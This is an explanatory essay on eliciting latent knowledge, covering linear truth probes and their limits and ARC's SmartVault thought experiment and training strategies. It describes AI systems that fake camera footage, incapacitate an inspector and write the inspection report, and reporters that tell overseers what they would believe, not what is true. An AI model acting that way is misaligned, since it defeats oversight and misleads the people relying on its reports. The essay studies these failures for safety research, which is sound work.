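# Eliciting latent knowledge, and why finding a concept direction is not the same as learning what a model believes

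## Activations, directions and probes

A trained AI system can work out a fact while computing its output and never state it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting such a system to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. The overseers can see every number the system computes, which raises the question of whether they can read the unstated fact from those numbers.

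In at least one small case, researchers have recovered information from a network's activations that was not explicit in its training data. Othello-GPT, a network that outputs moves in the board game Othello, was trained only on sequences of moves, with no board or rules. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) recovered the contents of the board's squares from the network's activations with over 99% accuracy.

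Checking a reading of what a language model takes to be true is much harder than checking a reading of an Othello board, which anyone can do by replaying the moves. The first difficulty is saying what a reading of the model's beliefs consists of.

### From text to activations

A language model takes in text and scores every word that could come next. It first cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's list separately. An activation is the list of numbers for one token after one layer.

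*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example. The model computes its prediction only from the last layer's activation at the last token, "in", so everything relevant about the earlier words has to reach that activation. A final multiplication turns the activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

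*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence therefore produces about 1.3 million numbers. Researchers looking for truth usually keep only the activation at the last token, where attention can gather information from the whole sentence. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out that the model also produces its next word from this position. A researcher who reads the activation and a user who reads the model's answer are therefore drawing on closely related numbers, though the researcher may choose an earlier layer.

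### Vectors, directions and cosine similarity

A list of numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. Its direction is the way the arrow points, regardless of length. For a simple example with three numbers instead of 4,096, the vector (1, 2, 2) has a length of 3, the square root of 1 + 4 + 4. Doubling every number gives (2, 4, 4), which is twice as long but has the same direction.

The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1) it is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, −2) it is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the vectors are at right angles. The dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which compares directions alone. All three vectors here have length 3, so the first pair has a cosine similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89, and the second pair has 0. Identical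 directions give 1 and opposite directions give −1.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, unlike in three, two directions chosen at random are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. A value of 0.3 between two fitted directions is therefore far more than chance would produce, but we learn very little from a value near zero. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers took near-zero values between concepts as evidence that a model represents them separately, until others observed that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too.

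A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use these almost perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because moving an activation along one concept's direction also moves it slightly along others.

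### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that takes an activation x and computes

score = w·x + b

where w is a vector of weights as long as the activation, w·x is their dot product and b is a constant. A positive score might stand for "true" and a negative one for "false". With w = (1, 2, 2) and b = −4, the activation (2, 1, 2) scores 2 + 2 + 4 − 4 = 4, and the activation (1, 0, 1) scores 1 + 0 + 2 − 4 = −1. Many probes then squeeze the score into a number between 0 and 1 that behaves like a probability; here the results would be 0.98 and 0.27. Since w is itself a vector, it has a direction, and when researchers announce that they have found a "truth direction" they usually mean the w of a probe like this one, or something close to it.

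The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The experimenter runs labelled examples through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores agree with the labels as well as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. (Other recipes get w by subtracting averages, or without labels at all.)

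A probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can separate almost any set of up to 4,097 examples, even if coin flips decide the labels, so matching the training labels proves nothing by itself. Experimenters therefore hold some examples back and test the finished probe on those. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. They paired the questions with true and false answers to get 5,918 examples. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) in LLaMA-7B, they trained a probe on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy on the held-back examples, and many did no better than chance.

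A probe's held-out score needs to be compared with a baseline. For Othello-GPT, always guessing the most likely contents of each square at each point in the game gives 62%, and a linear probe on an untrained copy of the network gives about 35%, so 99% on the trained network is impressive. Probes on untrained networks sometimes do much better. Alain and Bengio found that in an image classifier for handwritten digits, the random layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews another safeguard, the control task, in which the experimenter assigns random labels to words and checks how well a probe can learn them. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so one that does well on the control task deserves less credit for doing well on the real task. Linear probes tend to pass this check and more flexible ones tend to fail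 it, which is a large part of the case for keeping probes simple.

### AUROC

Accuracy is an awkward measure because it depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false" and on how many examples of each kind the test contains. TruthfulQA has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a probe that always answered "false" would be right about 56% of the time.

Many papers instead give the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 4, 2 and 1, and two false statements the scores 3 and 0. The 4 is higher than both false scores, while the 2 and the 1 are each higher than only the 0. The true statement therefore scores higher in four of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.67. Ties count as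 half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The constant b doesn't affect the AUROC, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order.

A detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 and still be poor. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector of illegal Othello moves that beats 0.5 for every kind of violation, although its scores for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily. An AUROC far below 0.5 is also informative, because a probe that had learned nothing would score 0.5. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC fell to nearly 0. The probes separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly but with the labels reversed, so they had picked up a feature that correlates positively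 with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Fitting a linear probe makes sense only if the concept lies along a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many concepts do. An early motivation for it was arithmetic with word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as if a fixed step led from male to female.

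Elhage and colleagues popularized the phrase with their formulation and gave reasons to expect it to hold. Most of a network's computation consists of multiplying and adding. If a concept lies along a direction, a unit in the next layer can pick it out with a single dot product, whereas retrieving a concept stored in a more tangled way would take several layers. These reasons show why directions are convenient to compute with, but they allow for many exceptions.

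The survey by Lee and colleagues lists models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. These exceptions rule out the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks store every concept as a direction. The weak version, that they store some concepts this way, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those concepts. Even the word arithmetic works inconsistently. One well-known set of word vectors got 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when the model, layer, concept and data are specified. That seems right, but few papers that rely on the hypothesis specify all four.

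Othello-GPT shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the choice of concept. Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty never exceeded 75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same network to classify squares as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, and reached 99.6%. Someone who had tried only the colours would have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board. Someone searching for "true" and "false" could make the same mistake if a model computes with a related concept instead.

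### Decodable, used, believed

The linear representation hypothesis is about how a network stores information. Researchers often go on to make claims about how the network uses that information, and then about what it thinks, but each of these claims needs different evidence.

Information is decodable when a probe can predict it from activations it was not trained on, better than sensible baselines can. This is a modest claim because, in the information-theoretic sense, no layer adds anything to the input, so whatever the activations reveal about a sentence was already in the sentence. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code of an image. The code holds more information, but a person could recognise the danger in time only from the photograph. Success with a linear probe shows that a layer holds the information in a convenient form. With a more powerful probe,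 even that is doubtful. The original Othello probes were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the model, computed the state of the board.

A model uses information if its output depends on it, and researchers can test this by changing the information and checking whether the output changes. Nanda and colleagues added their "mine" or "yours" direction to Othello-GPT's activations to flip a square, then compared the network's top predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it.

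Other decodable information appears to have little effect on a model's output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the activations, yet removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to the bracket it should match lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. However, edits inside the attention mechanism suggested that it does use the depth information, so the lack of change after removing the direction is weaker evidence of disuse than it looks.

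A single direction can also mix information a model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into thousands of components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for that purpose. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the model's True/False answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped the answer on 6%, and removing random components flipped it on 1%.

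A model can represent a claim in a decodable direction, and use that direction, without believing the claim. To continue a story about someone who is mistaken, a model needs to represent what that person thinks. It will use that representation to choose its words, but this doesn't mean it shares the mistake. A direction that tracked what most readers would accept could be decodable and used in the same way. Some critics argue that language models don't believe anything because they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a training goal does not determine how it is achieved, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction and humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. They are open to the conclusion that models have no beliefs, but they want criteria for deciding.

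The usual ways of measuring human belief, such as offering bets, are of little help with a language model, because it can't be paid for winning. Herrmann and Levinstein instead examine the model's internal representations, and propose that a representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions. It should be accurate on subjects where the model can be expected to have the facts. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite readings and a paraphrase gets the same one. The same method of reading it should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Finally, the model should use it as a belief. For example, if a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, and an experimenter pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start recommending a newspaper instead.

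No probe result on its own comes close to meeting all four, and the field's vocabulary can hide this. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) call the directions they study "belief directions", reasoning that a position along one resembles a degree of belief. But in their experiments, the readings for a sentence shifted when an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters came before it. They also concede that it is hard to separate a model's beliefs, if it has any, from beliefs that are common among people.

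## The problem as the Alignment Research Center posed it

Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a reading of a model's activations counts as a belief. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, instead imagined a system that has plainly worked out a fact its overseers need, and looked for a training method that would make the system report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and introduced most of its vocabulary in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They worked through one imaginary case in detail, without running experiments, and tested each proposed method by looking for a situation in which it would fail.

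### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a huge number of sensors and actuators (devices that move or switch things). The right combination of these could stop very sophisticated robbers, but no human knows how to operate them all, so the owner trains an AI to do it.

This AI includes a predictor, a model trained to take in the camera's footage so far and a sequence of actions the SmartVault could take, and to output the video the camera would show afterwards. Humans watch some of these predicted videos and judge how good they look, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then runs many action sequences through the predictor, and the SmartVault carries out the sequence with the video this second model rates highest.

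Humans can follow some of the action sequences, but the most effective ones may be far too complicated, so humans can judge those only by the predicted video. Suppose one plan traps the robber and leaves the diamond on its pedestal, while another lets the robber take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The two videos look the same, so the plans get the same score. If faking the picture is easier than stopping the robber, a thorough search may well find the fake first.

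Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling, has the thief tape a photo of the diamond to the lens. The AI might be able to stop any thief easily, but a plan that helps with the photo gets the same approval as one that keeps the diamond safe.

The owner could install many cameras that watch each other, or send someone to inspect the vault. Christiano and colleagues think such precautions are sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every sensor at once. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. They dislike the arrangement even where it works, because the owner would have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

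Another remedy is not to build AI systems that choose plans nobody understands. The Alignment Research Center worries that if such systems turn out to be very effective, someone will probably build them despite the risk. It therefore wants a method that keeps the powerful search for plans but removes the reward for tampering.

### The reporter and the baseline strategy

The predictor's accuracy is a reason to think such a method could exist. Once someone has tampered with the camera, its picture no longer depends on the room in the usual way, so a predictor that gets the picture right must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense.

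If the humans could ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room, they could reject every plan for which the answer is no, even without understanding how the tampering worked. The question is about a camera and a room, not about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. Nothing in the story gives the predictor a motive to deceive anyone. It predicts video, as its designers intended, and has no output for reporting on the diamond. A perfect detector of deceptive intentions might therefore find nothing wrong in the SmartVault.

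ARC adds a reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions in ordinary language. In the simplest picture, the predictor first infers what is happening and then generates video from the result, and the reporter is a second output head on the same network that uses the same inference to produce answers instead of video. A linear probe for truth is a very simple reporter.

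The overseers can't train the reporter on the cases that worry them, because they would often give the wrong answers themselves. Christiano and colleagues' baseline strategy is to train it only on situations where humans can be confident about what happened. For instance, a weak AI could operate the actuators. It might sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways obvious to anyone watching. Humans label these easy cases and hope the reporter will also answer honestly in hard ones.

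The hope has some basis, since the predictor already has an understanding of the situation, and translating it into words may be the most natural way to answer. But a reporter can also get every easy case right in another way, which Christiano and colleagues show using a simplified model of the predictor.

### Two Bayes nets

A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. Given the observed values of some variables, one can compute how likely each possible value of the others is. In the report's test case, the predictor does this with a very large net. Some of its variables might be high-level, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others very low-level, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the action sequence, computes probabilities for everything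 else, and outputs those for the second part of the video.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the humans also have a Bayes net in their heads, with different variables. A human who labels an example sees the first part of the video, the actions and the second part. The human infers the other variables from these and uses the relevant ones to answer the question.

A made-up example shows how much the two nets can differ. Suppose a plan repeatedly accesses one location in the camera's memory. In the humans' net, such a plan has a 50% chance of stopping the robber, a 49% chance of letting the robber take the diamond in plain view, and a 1% chance of letting the robber take it while the camera shows a fake. The video then shows the diamond on its pedestal. This rules out a theft in plain view, so the humans conclude that the diamond is safe with probability 50/51, or about 98%.

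The predictor's net includes the fact that this pattern of access corrupts neighbouring memory. It gives the plan a 5% chance of stopping the robber, a 5% chance of a theft in plain view and a 90% chance of a theft behind a fake picture. Given the same video, the probability that the diamond is safe is now 5/95, or about 5%.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers questions by using the variables in the predictor's net to compute the value of each variable in the human net. In the report's example, the human net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond, then picks the human net's value that matches its location. In the memory example, it would give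 a 5% chance that the diamond is safe.

Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part of the video from the predictor. It then runs the humans' inference on them and reports the result, which is 98% in the memory example. The human simulator therefore fills in the human net with what the humans would believe after watching the video, whereas the direct translator fills it in with what they should believe.

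The idea of a correct translation can seem vague in a story about diamonds, so Christiano and colleagues restate the example in Conway's Game of Life, where they can define everything exactly. The world is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead in the next step. The predictor represents possible histories of individual cells and gives each history a probability. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They have no concept of a cell and explain the counts with objects, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally.

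Now someone asks how likely it is that a D is at a certain place at a certain time. If P(t) is the probability that the predictor gives to history t, the two reporters compute

direct translator = sum over t of P(t) × (1 if the cells in t form a D there and then, otherwise 0)

human simulator = sum over t of P(t) × H(D there and then, given the counts in t)

where H is the probability that a person would reach from the counts alone. If two histories produce the same counts, they make the same contribution to the human simulator's answer for equal P(t), even if one contains a D and the other contains something that merely looks like one from a distance.

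### Identical losses and labelling errors

The usual training procedure, gradient descent, makes many small adjustments to a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The humans understand every situation in the baseline's training set, so what they would believe about it is correct. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore give the same answers to every training question and have the same loss. They differ only on plans that would fool the humans, and the training set has no such plans.

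Which reporter training produces then depends on other things, such as which one gradient descent reaches more easily. Christiano and colleagues reject the baseline because training might produce the human simulator, though they don't predict that it would. If it did, the search would again reward plans that fool people.

Human labellers also make mistakes. If they get 10 of 10,000 answers wrong, a perfect direct translator fails to match 10 labels, while a perfect human simulator reproduces the mistakes and so has the lower loss. Astral Codex Ten gives an everyday example in which someone trains a model on a list of answers marked right or wrong, but marks one of them incorrectly. The rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" then fits the whole list, while "tell the truth" fails on the mislabelled answer.

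Some earlier writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, treated labelling errors as the main obstacle. Christiano and colleagues set them aside because the baseline can fail even with perfect labels and there are several plausible ways to reduce errors. The overseers could penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, have an AI critic point out ways a label might be wrong, or recheck the few examples that influence the reporter most. The error rate a method can tolerate depends on how much data it needs. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will do, but a billion examples without a single error would require a rate of around one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think even this may be achievable with enough care. That seems optimistic for human labellers, but the argument about identical losses doesn't depend on it.

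ARC's later proposals in the report change the training data or add penalties meant to count against the human simulator. ARC could not show that any of them works in every case.

### What a solution has to achieve

The formal statement of ELK applies to any model that gradient descent can train. It begins with an "unaligned benchmark", which is the model that developers would have trained if they had ignored the problem. In the story this is the predictor. A solution consists of a modified model, which can also answer questions in natural language, and a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The trained model has to meet three conditions:

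1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, it has about the same loss as the benchmark.
3. When someone does ask a question, it doesn't give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer.

The first two conditions keep the solution competitive. If honest answers came only with a much slower or less accurate system, some developers would use the benchmark instead. The third condition concerns what the predictor knows, so it allows some false answers. If a robber's trick fools the predictor as well as the humans, the reporter may say that the diamond is safe and still satisfy the condition.

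The problem depends on what "knows" means, and Christiano and colleagues admit they have no formal definition. Instead, they list features that together would be strong evidence that a model gave answer A while knowing that answer A′ was better. Several of these features rule out a misunderstanding. The question has to be about something definite in the real world, which they call Z, and the two answers have to be very different. Z has to have observable effects that humans roughly understand. The model has to understand how humans use the relevant words well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, and it has to answer correctly where humans can judge Z for themselves.

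The remaining features tie knowledge to the model's success at its own task. Z has to affect the loss, in that the best output would have been different if Z had been different. Some feature of the model's computation has to be robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation has to cause a lower loss. On the particular input in question, that feature also has to make the model's output do much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would have done if A had been the better answer.

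The requirement that the correlation cause the lower loss is much stronger than decodability. Suppose that thefts from the SmartVault mostly happen at night. The predictor will have some feature for darkness, because dark rooms produce dark video, and a probe could use this feature to guess at thefts better than chance. But the feature lowers the loss because it matches the darkness, and it would lower the loss just as much if thefts were no more common at night. By ARC's criteria, then, the feature is no evidence that the predictor knows about thefts. In contrast, a feature for camera tampering lowers the loss because it matches the actual tampering. If it didn't match, the predicted video would be wrong.

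ARC's criterion also requires more than showing that a model uses a feature. Editing the darkness feature will change the predicted video, which shows that the predictor uses the feature, but the predictor doesn't use it as information about theft. To meet the criterion, an experimenter would also need to show that the predictor does well because the feature matches Z in particular. The Othello-GPT experiments come fairly close. Flipping a square in the network's activations changed its predictions to fit the altered board, and legal moves in Othello depend on the board, so a network that represents the board correctly will predict them better. The same claim is harder to make about truth in a language model, because the model is trained to predict text, including text that repeats false beliefs, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

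If a robber switches the SmartVault camera to a recorded loop and then takes the diamond, the predictor can produce perfect video from the switch onward without working out what the robber does next. It needs to represent the tampering, but it may never compute where the diamond is. Because ARC's criteria tie knowledge to the loss, the predictor would know that the camera is unreliable but might not know that the diamond is gone. It is therefore safer to ask whether the camera shows what is really in the room than to ask about the diamond.

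Christiano and colleagues don't claim that the features on their list are necessary for knowledge, or that anyone could test for them in an arbitrary model. They leave the final decision to human judgment, and expect a formal definition only once someone has solved the problem. A rough list is enough for rejecting a training method, because that takes only one case in which a model obviously knows a better answer than the one it gives, and so far every method has had such a case. The list is less help to someone who wants to certify that a probe reads a model's knowledge, because they have to show that the method always works.

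### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues also limit ELK to questions that already mean something to humans and whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening, which they call narrow elicitation. For example, if a robber quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off, the reporter must not say that the diamond is still there. But if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, either answer is acceptable.

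Several of their examples concern an AI that describes the world in unfamiliar terms. Such an AI might represent everything as constantly changing physical fields. If someone asks it at 7:06 whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, it ought to answer yes, even though nothing in its description stays the same from one minute to the next. Humans use "the same chair" to explain why the chair looks as it did at 7:05. If someone has secretly swapped in an identical chair, the new chair looks the same because that person chose a good match, and it would be plainly wrong for the AI to answer that this is the old chair and nothing has happened to it.

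The human concept can even be mistaken. Suppose the humans believe that flu is caused by a bad vapour called miasma, while the AI models it as caused by viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party. The authors' intuition is that the AI should agree that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that the humans call miasma. If a terrorist looked up the guest list and poisoned all ten, the AI should not attribute the illnesses to miasma, even though the humans would see the same pattern. The authors would never use this case against a proposed method, because the concept of miasma is too poor to support clear answers.

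When humans watch a video of people who seem safe and happy, they assume that the people are fine and the camera recorded them. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish this simple history from others that would produce the same video. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture of a person, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. The reporter doesn't have to explain how any of this came about. It can answer "something beyond your understanding happened", as long as it doesn't say the simple history is true.

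Tracing the history can also replace an unclear question with clear ones. An AI asked to put a strawberry on a plate might assemble one from atoms, and there may be no fact about whether the result is a strawberry. But the owner can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

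ARC thinks there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people alive, healthy and free to think, people can leave the harder questions about what they want to their future selves. And if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. However, narrow elicitation doesn't cover subtle manipulation. A ten-second advertisement might steer someone's values over several years in a way that no human understands and that looks like chance. ARC has only a tentative plan for such cases, which relies on comparing the person's conclusions with those they would have reached after seeing other advertisements.

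### Ontology identification

An AI's ontology is the set of basic concepts it computes with. The direct translator has to connect the predictor's ontology to the humans', which gets harder the more the two differ. ARC's announcement of the report describes this mapping between two models of the world as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor does inference in a model that corresponds somehow to the human one, so the main task is to find the correspondence. They credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had been interested in the problem long before.

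In the standard example of an ontology mismatch, humans think in terms of solid objects and fluids, while the AI represents only atoms. The example is useful, but Christiano and colleagues don't think such a mismatch is very likely, and they expect translation would be relatively easy if it did occur. The AI's model could also be more abstract than ours. For example, an AI might make long-term predictions from principles of sociology that never refer to the beliefs or wishes of individual people. It would still predict quite well what people say, so a reporter could easily learn to imitate them without finding the proper translation.

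The Alignment Research Center worries most about a mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones that has no simple description. Researchers recognise some of the computations inside a large language model but can make little sense of many others. These may use familiar concepts that nobody has identified yet, but some may work in ways that have no short explanation, and larger models could be harder to understand. It would then become less clear whether a model's statements reflect what it has worked out or only predict what a human would say.

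Christiano and colleagues compare the task to receiving, from aliens, the program that simulates our universe. Humanity might need tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules unaided. With the program running in front of them, people might find themselves and their surroundings in it within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. The authors want to describe how people would recognise a correct match in any model they might receive, instead of relying on it being obvious. A training method could then reward reporters for matching in the way described.

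Ontology identification is only part of ELK. The predictor might also train other models while it runs, or plan its own computations to predict better, and those inner processes could have their own latent knowledge. ARC was very unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Objections to the assumptions

In ARC's story, the predictor can be arbitrarily alien, but it must also contain something that corresponds to a human idea such as "the diamond is in the room". These assumptions can conflict. A predictor might be so different from us that no part of its computation matches "diamond" better than many others do, and then there would be no direct translator to find. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski treats semantics, the problem of what gives an internal state its meaning, as central to ELK.

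Christiano and colleagues say they cannot precisely specify the functions that lead from the predictor's variables to the human ones, or explain "why we should expect them to exist". Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so a translator could in effect go from the predictor's net to reality and from reality to the human net. They argue that research can start without a general theory, because in cases like the Game of Life the right translation is clear and the known methods still fail. If a method worked in all the clear cases, the philosophical problem would return, but they would regard getting that far as significant progress.

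"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that real networks don't do inference in one neat Bayes net. It argues that a trained model could work this way at least some of the time, so a training method meant to work in every case has to work in this one too. The report also sees no reason why a messier predictor would make it easier to train an honest reporter. These arguments support using the Bayes net to find faults in training methods, but they don't show how often those faults would appear in practice.

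ARC insists that a proposal work in every case. In a January 2023 review of the announcement, a participant in ARC's contest for ELK proposals found it strange to reject a proposal over a single counterexample, and thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk. The reviewer had read the report's reasons for its approach and didn't find them compelling.

The main reason is that a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI systems surpass humans in important areas, with little warning and little time to find another. The authors add that they can test an idea on paper much faster than in an experiment, and that knowing where a method breaks shows experimenters what to measure. They also acknowledge that ELK may turn out to be easy in practice because the baseline works. An argument of this kind can show that a method could fail, but experiments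 are needed to find out how likely it is to fail in a given model.

The same reviewer reported that many people were confused about what ELK assumes. Some asked where the predictor comes from, and whether the proposal requires a superhuman system that has not already overpowered everyone. The report only partly answers these questions. It describes a predictor that only predicts, and leaves models with their own goals mostly to an appendix, where the authors say they have very little idea how hard ELK would be for such models.

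In December 2021, ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would be much closer to solving ELK, or at least to understanding why it is so difficult. Individual views differed; Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the overall picture. ARC then offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies, and one contest update listed awards totaling $70,000 to 8 of the 25 people whose proposals it had evaluated. In January 2023, a reviewer of the announcement wrote that, as far as they knew, ELK was still an open problem.

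## Training strategies and the counterexamples to them

ARC could describe a world in which its baseline strategy produces the human simulator, the reporter that answers as a human watching the video would, so it rejected the strategy. It tested every later idea the same way. Christiano and colleagues present this test as a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for ways they could fail.

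### Builder and breaker

In each round, the builder proposes a strategy, and the breaker responds with a test case that describes how the predictor might work and how the humans might answer questions. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder can still argue that the case is impossible, or that training would find the good reporter after all. The breaker needs a new case if that argument succeeds; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

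The players leave many details vague. A builder might start with a rough idea, and the breaker then tries to defeat every strategy of that kind at once. Christiano and colleagues compare this to an informal mathematical proof, which is acceptable as long as someone could fill in the gaps if asked.

A single conceivable failure is enough to defeat a strategy, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a guarantee that holds however capable the predictor becomes. A counterexample rules out that guarantee without showing that a dishonest reporter is likely. ARC acknowledges in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Even many counterexamples do not prove that ELK is impossible, since each defeats only one strategy or family of strategies. A strategy that survives may still fail in a case nobody has thought of.

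### Changing who supplies the labels

In the baseline, every label comes from a human who watches the video, so a reporter that imitates this human gets a perfect score. The builder's next three strategies add examples that would fool this human but that someone else can label correctly.

A trusted human could operate the SmartVault, try to fool the observers, and then label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws. The operator thinks of a few and exploits one. An observer thinks of a different few, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and wrongly concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gets such training questions wrong, while the direct translator, which answers from what the predictor has worked out, gets them right.

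The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred flaws. The reporter only has to analyze the video as well as the predictor does, not draw every possible conclusion from it. If the operator's trick fools the predictor too, the direct translator also answers wrongly and has no advantage over this reporter. The two reporters' answers differ only when the SmartVault exploits something that no human knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

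The builder could therefore try to teach the humans what they are missing, using AI assistants that propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep these assistants honest, including debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work. An operator who had learned new science could then use it in plans that would fool an ordinary observer.

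The counterexample is a case where this strategy needs too much computation. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which keeps whatever improves its predictions, whether or not anyone could understand it. For example, training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation than training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK is allowed only slightly more computation than the original predictor, so the humans could reach that limit without understanding everything the predictor has learned. The bad reporter then imitates the best-informed humans that can be produced within the limit.

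The last of these strategies, imitative generalization, gives the humans the benefit of gradient descent. A procedure searches over changes to their model of the world, estimates how well they would predict the video after each change, and selects the best one. If that change adds facts about transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" alone, the humans can use the improved model to label more examples. But the best-predicting model might have no variables for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it would predict the video very well but not know how to say whether the diamond was in the room.

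### Penalties on the reporter

The Alignment Research Center suspects that better data alone will not solve ELK, and that the training loss has to depend on how the reporter works inside. A penalty changes the quantity that training minimises to

loss = errors on the training questions + penalty on the reporter

The direct translator and the human simulator make the same errors in training, so the one with the smaller penalty wins.

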